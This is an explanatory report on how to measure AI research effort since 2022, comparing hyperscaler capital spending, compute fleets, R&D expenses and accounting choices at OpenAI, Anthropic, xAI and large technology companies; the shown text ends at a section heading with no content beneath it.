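# Measuring AI Research Effort Since 2022: Dollars, Researchers, Compute and Papers

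## What is research effort, and why measure it in AI?

Research effort is the amount of resources a field uses in a given period to find improvements. In artificial intelligence (AI), those resources are mainly people and computing power. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pay researchers to think of better ways to build AI systems, and buy or rent very large numbers of specialized chips to test their ideas. Spending, staff, chips and published papers have all grown since 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but at very different rates, so the measured growth in research effort depends on which of these is counted.

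Effort is an input to research, and the resulting improvements are the output, which has to be measured separately. A common measure of output is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power ("compute") a developer needs to train a model to a fixed standard. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure would be the same whether ten people or ten thousand had done the research, so it doesn't measure effort.

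One reason to measure input as well as output is that AI research output is hard to measure precisely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5 times and another of 10 times for the yearly gain in efficiency across the whole process of building a model. Over three years, these compound to gains of about 43 times and 1,000 times. A second reason is that dividing output by input gives research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort. But the main reason is that input measures bear on an argument about what is left to discover.

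### From heavy search to few easy gains

Some improvements take more work to find than others, and researchers tend to try the easy and promising ones first. If ten times as many people look, they should find the easy ones sooner, leaving fewer at any later date. So in a field that many people have searched hard, it is unlikely that everyone has missed a large, easy gain, and each further gain should take more work than the last. Forecasters use this reasoning when they ask whether a small group on a small budget could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, which looks less likely the more crowded the field is.

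In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) developed a formal economic model to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances because a new technique has to outperform a better existing one.

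In the simplest case of such a search, every draw comes from the same distribution, and the chance that the nth draw is the best so far is 1/n. That is one in ten for the tenth draw and one in a thousand for the thousandth. These chances add up to about 0.7 between draw n and draw 2n, however large n is, so each doubling of cumulative search yields the same expected number of breakthroughs. To keep breakthroughs coming at a steady rate, the field has to double its cumulative search at regular intervals, which means that yearly effort must grow exponentially.

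The weak point is the assumption that the distribution stays the same. New resources can change it, because some ideas cannot be tried without a big enough cluster of chips, and others help little in small models but a lot in large ones. There is some evidence of this in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The estimated efficiency gains are about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the largest scale. If that is right, part of what researchers have found helps only in models that few earlier teams could have afforded to train.

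A tenfold rise in compute therefore uses up easy improvements that were already available and makes new ones available, and the size of the rise doesn't show which effect is larger. Growth in the number of researchers, with their compute unchanged, would be clearer evidence that the easy improvements are running out.

Research effort is also concentrated on a few approaches. When thousands of teams refine one design, that is good evidence that the design has few easy improvements left, but weak evidence about approaches that almost nobody funds. Some people reply that money goes where returns are likely, so a neglected approach is usually neglected for a reason. That reply is strongest when researchers can predict the returns, which they often can't.

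### The economists' measure: effective researchers

The best-known attempt to compare effort with results across many fields is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from an identity:

growth = research productivity × effective researchers

and they measure the second term with money:

effective researchers = R&D spending ÷ pay of a skilled worker

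Dividing a research and development (R&D) budget by the salary of a skilled worker gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. This removes budget growth that comes only from rising salaries, and it expresses a laboratory's spending on equipment and staff in the same unit.

Suppose a company spends $300 million a year on research when a skilled worker costs $300,000 a year. Its research effort is then 1,000 effective researchers. Some years later it spends $900 million, and a skilled worker costs $450,000. It now has 2,000 effective researchers, so its effort has doubled while its spending has tripled. If its products improve at the same percentage rate as before, its research productivity has halved.

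Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the regularity by which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Four decades include about twenty doublings, so each took on average roughly 15 percent more researchers than the last. Anyone tracking only the output would have seen a steady trend and missed this increase in effort. Bloom and colleagues report the same pattern of rising effort and sharply falling productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

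Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study that followed US firms' patents over 45 years. The study found that patents per unit of R&D were rising, with no systematic decline in patenting after controlling for research inputs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, which do not all rise and fall together. Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure output in patents, transistors or economic growth. A careful measure of effort is useful whichever side is right, because both calculate research productivity by dividing output by effort.

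### Why AI strains the measure

Dividing spending by pay works well when most of the spending is on pay, which isn't the case in AI. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the money and computing hardware behind AI. Its *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, compute costs more than everything else combined, including salaries and marketing.

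In the extreme case, a developer spends its whole research budget on compute. If the budget doubles, the price of compute halves and skilled pay rises by 10 percent, the developer can run four times as many experiments. But the formula gives only 1.8 times as much research effort, because it divides the budget by skilled pay instead of the price of compute.

Salaries can cause an error in the other direction. If companies bid against each other for the same few hundred specialists, an economist who divides their budgets by the pay of skilled workers in general will mistake the higher salaries for additional researchers.

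A better price index would solve both problems, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper fast and wages do not. One alternative is to keep the inputs separate, as *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does, with capital as one input and the number of people in AI research jobs as the other. Combining them into a single total requires deciding how far compute can replace people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers to that question from two versions of their model.

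The number of effective researchers is still a reasonable first measure for AI, if taken literally as the number of skilled people the same money could have hired. It is a poor guide to how many experiments the field ran.

### Where a developer's dollar goes

Only part of an AI company's spending is research effort. Epoch AI used press reports about Anthropic's finances to estimate a detailed breakdown of the company's 2025 spending.

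About 42 cents went on R&D compute, the computing power the company used to develop models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how developers use it. They run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text or other training material produced by a model), test which ideas are worth committing to, and train models that they never release. The final training run comes last and produces the model that the public gets.

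The final run is the best-known part of R&D compute, but it took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If Anthropic divided its compute in the same way, which is a guess, its 42 cents would split into about 4 for final runs and 38 for the rest, which is called experiment compute. Experiment compute is the closest category in the accounts to search, because the developer has mostly decided what to build by the time a final run starts. The match is imperfect, because experiment compute also includes making synthetic data, which is often closer to production than to discovery.

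About 28 cents went on serving, which means running finished models for customers. Serving is one kind of inference, the general term for running a trained model. Researchers also run models inside the company to write code or produce training data, and that inference counts as research.

The remaining 30 cents or so covered staff and all other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate for Anthropic. Staff costs included the salaries of salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Even if the entire 30 cents had gone to researchers, compute would still have been the larger part of research spending.

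Spending is also growing very quickly. According to figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, about as much as the company spent on everything in all of 2025.

### Stocks and flows

Research effort can be measured as a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of chips in a company's data centers. A flow is an amount per period, such as the money the company spends in a year.

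Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's stock of computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power capacity that the company disclosed for its data centers. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by its rated operations per second. OpenAI's annual spending on compute is a flow. The company has committed to spend roughly $50 billion in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI.

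Research effort is a flow, meaning the amount of a resource that a field uses in a given period. For compute, it can be measured as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run for research. Fleet size and yearly purchases are only indirect measures, and purchases can be very misleading about growth. If a company starts with 100,000 chips, then buys 50,000 in the first year and 100,000 in the second, its purchases double but its fleet grows by two thirds, from 150,000 to 250,000. If it buys another 100,000 in the third year, its purchases are flat but its fleet grows by 40 percent. As long as research gets a constant share of the chips, research effort grows at the same rate as the fleet.

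Recorded spending also depends on whether a company buys or rents its chips. A company that buys $5 billion of chips and uses them for five years records $5 billion of investment in the first year and nothing afterwards, though it may do as much research in the fifth year as in the first. A company that rents the same chips pays a similar amount each year. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending that year covers what it paid cloud providers but not what those providers had spent to build the data centers.

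### The candidate measures

People measure research effort in several ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a hub that collects some of the data, including staff counts and compute spending.

- Capital expenditure, or capex, counts the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, in the year they buy them and whatever they later use them for.
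- R&D expense counts the research and development line in a company's accounts, which covers staff, compute and the other costs of developing products and models, and which an economist can divide by skilled pay to get effective researchers.
- Experiment compute counts the computing power that developers use to develop models, minus the final training runs of the models they release.
- Research staff counts the people who work on improving AI, and whoever does the counting must now decide what to do about AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks on their own.
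- Publication counts cover the papers that researchers make public, and so leave out whatever companies keep to themselves.

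## How much of the capital spent on AI data centers goes to research?

Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Journalists and investors follow these companies' capital expenditure closely, but probably only about a fifth of it buys computing power for research at the leading AI developers. The rest buys warehouses, ordinary cloud servers, AI chips that serve customers, and other things, so growth in capital expenditure doesn't necessarily mean growth in AI research.

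### What the hyperscalers have spent

*Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by Charles Fitzgerald on his blog Platformonomics, puts the four biggest spenders' capex in 2025 at $416 billion: $134.7 billion for Amazon, $118 billion for Microsoft, $91.5 billion for Google and $72.2 billion for Meta.

Other totals for the same year differ a little because companies define capex differently. Amazon's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives cash capex of $128.3 billion, which would bring the total for the four to about $410 billion. Fitzgerald's figure also includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases with borrowed money. At Microsoft these leases came to $29 billion, about a quarter of its capex. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle, counts cash spending and new finance leases consistently across companies,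 and reports a total of nearly $500 billion.

For earlier years, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) gives totals of $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024. The blog's 2022 total, from *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), is $127 billion but leaves out Meta. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022, which would leave about $32 billion for Meta. Vanguard's figure is a reasonable starting point for 2022 because the two series nearly agree in 2023 and 2025, although they differ by $10 billion in 2024.

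| Year | Capex of the four largest spenders | Change from the year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | | Vanguard |
| 2023 | $155 billion | −3% | Platformonomics |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% | Platformonomics |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% | Platformonomics |
| 2026 (plans) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% | Fitzgerald |

In late October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists plans at that time of $195–205 billion for Google and $135–145 billion for Meta. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, $210 billion of it in the third quarter. Another quarter at that rate would bring them to about $725 billion, so the plans look realistic.

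### Capex that has little to do with AI

Amazon is the clearest case of a company whose capex goes well beyond AI. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only 72 percent of its capex in 2025. Nearly $40 billion went to the rest of the company, which has warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. Fitzgerald says the most common error people make with Amazon's figures is attributing all of its capex to AWS.

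At the other three companies, nearly all capex now goes to data centers, but data centers also store email and run ordinary business software. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, estimates that roughly 75 percent of the five largest companies' 2026 capex is tied directly to AI. That figure is a rough guide because it was a forecast and no company publishes the split.

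Total capex includes other assets, so it overstates the level of AI spending but probably understates its growth. In 2023 the four companies' total capex fell slightly while Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled, partly because companies were moving money toward AI within flat budgets. Meta, for instance, cut its capex that year while redirecting spending to AI.

AI capex may have grown much faster than total capex. If AI took a quarter of the total in 2022 and three quarters in 2025, AI capex grew from about $40 billion to $312 billion, nearly eightfold, while total capex grew 2.6-fold. The 2022 share is a guess, but any rise in AI's share would mean that AI capex grew faster than the total.

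### One purchase, many years of use

Capex counts an asset only in the year it is bought, even though the asset may be used for many years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centers seven to 40 years. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment.

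Epoch AI has modeled the costs of a typical data center with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. Building and equipping it takes $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, and running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. To compare the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

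Here n is the life of the asset in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. The factor is the constant yearly payment that would repay one dollar of investment, plus that return, over the asset's life. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings and power equipment, which last longer.

Its totals imply that the $38 billion consists of roughly $24 billion of servers and networking and $14 billion of everything else. The yearly cost is then:

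- servers and networking: $24 billion × 0.24 ≈ $5.8 billion
- buildings and power equipment: $14 billion × 0.13 ≈ $1.8 billion
- running costs: $0.9 billion

The sum is about $8.5 billion a year. If the owner paid for everything in one year, its capital spending that year would be about four and a half times that amount.

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates it at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The up-front cost is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

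Companies spread these costs over time through depreciation, a yearly charge as assets are used up. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* shows that capex rose 74 percent from 2024 to 2025, to $91.4 billion, while depreciation rose 38 percent to $21.1 billion. The gap in growth rates was wider at Meta, where capex rose 84 percent to $72.2 billion and depreciation and amortization rose 20 percent to $18.6 billion (Meta, 2026).

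Depreciation lags capital spending partly because it starts only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet warns that this can take months to years after purchase, because it has to acquire land, construct buildings and install the machines. Some capital spending in 2025 therefore went to assets that researchers could not use that year.

Depreciation is closer than capital spending to the resources that a company uses up in a year, but it has limits as a measure of research effort. It still covers offices and search servers, it depends on the company's own estimate of how long a chip will last, and it does not show who uses the chips.

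### Who uses the chips

The companies don't publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers using a method described in its *AI Chip Owners*. It first estimates sales from chip vendors' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press reports, then divides the chips among buyers. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, with one Google TPUv7, for example, counting as about 2.3. It then runs many simulations with different assumptions about sales and buyers' shares, and publishes the median and a range.

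The data show who owns the chips, which can differ greatly from who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so Epoch AI assigns the chips they use to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The hyperscalers' capital spending therefore already includes most of the hardware behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's research, and adding the two developers' compute bills to it would count the same chips twice.

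Hyperscalers rent some chips to cloud customers, give some to their own AI laboratories, and use others to run products. Epoch AI could not tell which of these uses takes the most computing power. Many of the products are recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. These systems can be very large, and some of Meta's use the transformer, the same basic design as a chatbot's language model.

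Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three probably had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the world total. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including that computing capacity might raise the three labs' share by up to 5 percentage points.

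The estimate of how many AI chips are operating worldwide depends on the assumed delay between sale and installation. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but they often record a sale when the chips reach a server manufacturer, before they go into a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and later that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter, so it counted the chips sold by the end of September as those operating at the end of December.

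With a delay of two quarters, the total falls from 16 million H100-equivalents to 12 million. Sales are growing so fast that each extra quarter of delay removes about 4 million. A longer delay doesn't lower the estimates for OpenAI and xAI, because they are based mainly on data centers already in operation. Three developers that together have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents would have 21 percent of 16 million and 28 percent of 12 million, which accounts for most of Epoch AI's range.

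### How Google and Meta divide their fleets

The research share of Google's and Meta's capital spending is harder to estimate, because each company splits its computing capacity between a leading AI laboratory and other businesses. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI computing capacity.

Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud. That half includes running Gemini, the model family of its laboratory Google DeepMind, for business customers. The other half covers DeepMind's research, recommender systems and other internal work. DeepMind's models therefore account for more than half of the total only if serving Gemini through the cloud takes more computing power than all the internal work unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that it takes less, which puts DeepMind's share slightly under half. That would be around 2 million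 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million, and Epoch AI would not say which had more because the two figures are so close.

Outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's computing fleet to recommender systems and half to frontier AI (work on the most capable general models). Meta had told investors that January that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business (quoted in Platformonomics, 2025). Later that year it reorganized around Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, promised the division enormous computing power, and began renting chips from other companies. The equal split may therefore have been out of date by December.

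Epoch AI assumes that the two laboratories each get about half of their parent company's fleet, which together comes to about 15 percent of the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for another 20 to 30 percent, bringing the share of the five richest developers to 35 to 45 percent. Epoch AI therefore thinks these five probably used less than half of the world total.

This conclusion is fairly robust. If Google and Meta gave their laboratories 30 percent of their chips, and the other three developers had 20 percent of the world total, the five would use about 30 percent of the world total. If the laboratories got 70 percent and the other three had 30 percent, the five would use about 53 percent. Their share exceeds half only if the installation delay is long and the laboratories' shares are large.

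The developers also use this computing power to serve their customers, so only part of it goes to research. If three quarters of capex goes to AI, the five developers use 35 to 50 percent of AI capacity, and 60 percent of their computing power goes to research and development, then their research accounts for 16 to 23 percent of capex. The 60 percent comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, and other developers may differ a lot. The calculation also assumes that developers use new capacity in the same proportions as old, and it leaves out research at universities, smaller companies and most Chinese developers. I would not put much weight on the exact range, but the numbers would have to be quite different for the share to exceed half.

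### What capex is good for

Capex figures are available sooner and are much more certain than the estimates that could replace them, such as those of who owns and uses the chips. Auditors check the yearly figures, and companies publish the quarterly ones within about a month of the quarter's end. The companies also file them in a standard electronic format, which Epoch AI used to build a series for all five hyperscalers without relying on analysts or press reports.

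Capex also limits the experiments developers can run later, because it pays for the data centers they will use. Adding capacity can take a long time. Google had experienced buyers and a global network of data centers when ChatGPT appeared, but still took more than a year to noticeably speed up construction. High capex in 2026 is therefore a better indicator of the computing power available for research in 2027 and 2028 than of research in 2026.

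This limit is loose for now because the leading developers can grow by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world total also quadrupled every year, which would require capex to more than double annually even as chips got cheaper. Capex would then track the growth of research much more closely than it does now.

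But some new capacity is not counted in the hyperscalers' capex. Meta put its large Louisiana data center project into a separate company, of which it owns 20 percent, and will pay to use the buildings. Fitzgerald notes that Meta will record those payments as operating costs. As these arrangements spread, capex figures will exclude more of the computing power that companies control.

### How fast capex has grown

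Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' cash capex grew about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The starting date affects this rate because 2023 was a weak year. From 2022 through 2025, the four largest spenders' capex grew only about 38 percent a year.

The leading developers' spending on computing power has grown much faster than the four hyperscalers' capital spending. Epoch AI puts the growth at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Over the same period, the hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $155 billion to a yearly rate of about $840 billion, 5.4 times as much.

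The difference is smaller when both are measured in chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That capacity has grown faster than capex partly because AI chips deliver about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, and partly because companies had few chips in 2022 compared with what they bought afterwards.

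The capex of the four largest spenders grew 2.6-fold, from $159 billion in 2022 to $416 billion in 2025. If they carry out their plans for 2026, it will reach 4.5 to 4.7 times its 2022 level.

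## How much do AI companies spend on research and development?

A company's research and development (R&D) expense measures its research effort better than its capital expenditure does, because it includes researchers' pay and excludes most spending on the chips used to serve customers. OpenAI's R&D expense was $19.18 billion in 2025, about two and a half times its 2024 level. But companies differ in what they count as R&D, and Anthropic reports a single figure for the computing costs of research and of serving customers.

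### What accounting rules count as R&D

Under US accounting rules, research is a planned search for new knowledge, and development is turning knowledge into a new product or a significant improvement to an existing one. R&D costs include staff pay, materials, outside contractors and a share of overheads. Companies must leave out routine work on existing products, quality control during production, and market research. They generally have to record R&D as an expense in the year they do the work, instead of spreading it over later years as they would the cost of a building.

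This definition covers more than research effort. It includes the final training run, although most of the experimentation is over by then. It also includes product engineering, so the salary of an engineer who adds a shopping feature to a chatbot goes on the same line as that of someone testing a new training method.

Companies record stock-based pay on the same line as an employee's salary, so R&D expense includes the shares they give their researchers. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but operating income of $1.6 billion on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and donations of shares. The difference of about $2.3 billion was 14 percent of its operating expenses. The expense for shares depends on their value on the day the company grants them, so a rising valuation can increase R&D expense without any additional research. At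 some startups, employees receive their shares only if the company goes public, and several years of stock-based pay then appear in the accounts at once.

Chips are an exception to the rule that companies record R&D costs immediately, because a company can use them for something else when an experiment ends. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, and counts the share used by researchers as R&D. A company that rents chips records the whole rent, including the owner's profit. An experiment on Google's own chips therefore probably adds less to Google's R&D expense than the same experiment on rented chips would add to OpenAI's.

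### OpenAI's audited accounts

The best spending figures available for any leading AI developer are OpenAI's, because they divide spending by purpose. OpenAI is a private company, but the writer Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from its audited financial statements. The Financial Times independently verified the documents. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was still inclined to reserve judgment on leaked numbers until OpenAI files for a public share sale.

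| OpenAI expense line | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.8-fold |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2-fold |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7-fold |
| Total | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | 2.7-fold |

R&D was 63 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2024 and 56 percent in 2025. R&D's share fell because other costs, especially sales and marketing, grew even faster than R&D spending.

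The nearly eightfold rise in losses in Zitron's headline is a poor measure of spending because it includes a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of financial instruments, not from research. OpenAI recorded that loss when it converted to a for-profit company in 2025.

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, and OpenAI could reasonably report the cost of serving them under any of three expense lines. It could go under cost of revenue, with the cost of serving subscribers, or under sales and marketing, as a way of winning new subscribers. Some of it could also go under R&D if OpenAI uses the conversations to improve its models. The published figures don't show which OpenAI chose.

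OpenAI probably books most of the cost of free users under cost of revenue or R&D rather than sales and marketing, despite the rapid growth of sales and marketing expenses. Microsoft was its main supplier of computing power, and of the $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft that OpenAI recorded in 2025, only $527 million was under sales and marketing. This inference would be wrong if other suppliers provided most of the computing power for free users.

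The choice affects the level of R&D expense more than its growth. Suppose R&D included $1 billion for serving free users in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. Without that spending, R&D would have been $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.2 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase instead of 2.5-fold. The growth rate would be badly wrong only if the share of R&D spent on serving free users differed greatly between the two years, for example because OpenAI had moved the cost from one expense line to another.

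### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus containing its accounts. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later.

Anthropic's prospectus lists a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports $9.863 billion for the third quarter and notes that the line covers more than serving customers. The line is therefore neither an R&D expense nor a cost of revenue, and is not comparable with either of OpenAI's lines.

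| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

The ratio for early 2025 comes from the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and gives a rough lower limit on research spending. If serving customers cost no more than those customers paid, it took at most $0.38 billion of the $0.94 billion compute bill. At least 60 percent of the bill would then have gone to something else, presumably mostly research. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice the compute bill, so the same reasoning no longer gives a lower limit.

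Two further numbers would solve the problem. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the prospectus does not report how many tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers, or the cost per token. A token is a small piece of text or other data, and the unit in which Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales. With both numbers, an outsider could calculate:

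serving cost = tokens processed for customers × cost per token

R&D compute ≈ compute and infrastructure expense − serving cost

Strauss and O'Reilly point out that US regulators already require oil producers to report their output and average cost per barrel. They want regulators to require the same of AI developers, with a common definition of a token.

Staff costs are also hard to isolate. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 imply operating expenses of about $34.5 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 55 percent. The other $15.7 billion included pay for all employees, commissions to cloud companies that resell Claude, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

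Those commissions also make Anthropic's total costs hard to compare with OpenAI's. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some similar sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Suppose the cut is $20, and each company spends $40 on R&D and $20 on everything else. R&D is then 50 percent of costs under Anthropic's method and 67 percent under OpenAI's. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the difference could be substantial.

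Anthropic's compute line may grow more slowly than its computing power in the next few years, because the company is leasing more equipment directly. Until recently it mostly bought computing services from cloud providers and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. Its accounts treat the equipment leases, which include $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, more like purchases. Under US rules, part of the payments on such a lease counts as interest, which companies report separately from operating expenses.

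### SpaceX's AI segment

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, before going public in June 2026. Its prospectus reports AI as a separate segment. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* says that the segment had negative free cash flow of $14 billion in 2025 and brought in 6.7 percent of the company's revenue, excluding older advertising income from the social network X.

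Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. Much of the $14 billion may therefore have gone toward building data centers that will last for years, and the figure is a poor measure of how much research xAI did in 2025.

Some of those data centers don't serve xAI's own research. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs to May 2029. Forlini (2026) puts the total value of a series of deals between the two companies at up to $120.5 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. As with the hyperscalers, adding SpaceX's spending to Anthropic's would count the same chips twice.

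### Large technology companies and official surveys

The largest technology companies have published R&D figures for decades. Those in their annual reports, rounded to the nearest billion dollars, are:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $40 billion | $45 billion | $49 billion | $61 billion | 1.5-fold |
| Meta | $35 billion | $38 billion | $44 billion | $57 billion | 1.6-fold |
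| Microsoft (years ending in June) | $25 billion | $27 billion | $30 billion | $32 billion | 1.3-fold |
| Amazon (technology and infrastructure) | $73 billion | $86 billion | $89 billion | $109 billion | 1.5-fold |

Alphabet's R&D total for 2025 is about three times OpenAI's, but it also covers Android phones, search, advertising tools and self-driving cars, so Google did not necessarily do three times as much AI research. Meta's total also covers virtual reality headsets, on which it has spent many billions of dollars, and Microsoft's also covers Windows, office software and video games.

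Amazon's figure is the least suitable for measuring research spending. The company doesn't report R&D separately, and the line people usually quote instead includes the costs of running its data centers. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, for example, that line includes the depreciation and electricity for those chips, which are costs of a service Amazon sells.

Alphabet's accounts give a clue to the size of its central AI research. The company groups the cost of developing its general AI models with central costs such as legal settlements and philanthropy, rather than charging it to its search or cloud businesses. This group lost $10.5 billion in 2024, about a fifth of Alphabet's R&D expense that year. If most of the cost of developing Gemini is in this group, the great majority of Alphabet's R&D spending went to other work.

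As with capital expenditure, total R&D spending can grow slowly while the AI part grows very fast. Suppose AI made up 10 percent of a $40 billion budget in 2022 and 40 percent of a $60 billion budget in 2025. The total budget would have grown 1.5-fold, while spending on AI research grew sixfold, from $4 billion to $24 billion.

Official statistics have a similar problem on a larger scale. The US National Science Foundation surveys businesses about R&D every year, using an international definition that covers creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or find new applications for it. The total for 2022 was about $690 billion. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2024 was about 1 percent of that, so the leading AI developers could double their R&D budgets without much effect on the national total.

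A survey can avoid this problem by asking each company how much of its R&D concerns AI, but the answers depend on what companies call AI. A bank that adjusts its fraud detection software and a laboratory that trains a frontier model might both report AI research. Survey results also take a year or more to appear, and some AI budgets more than double in that time.

### From dollars to researchers and chip-hours

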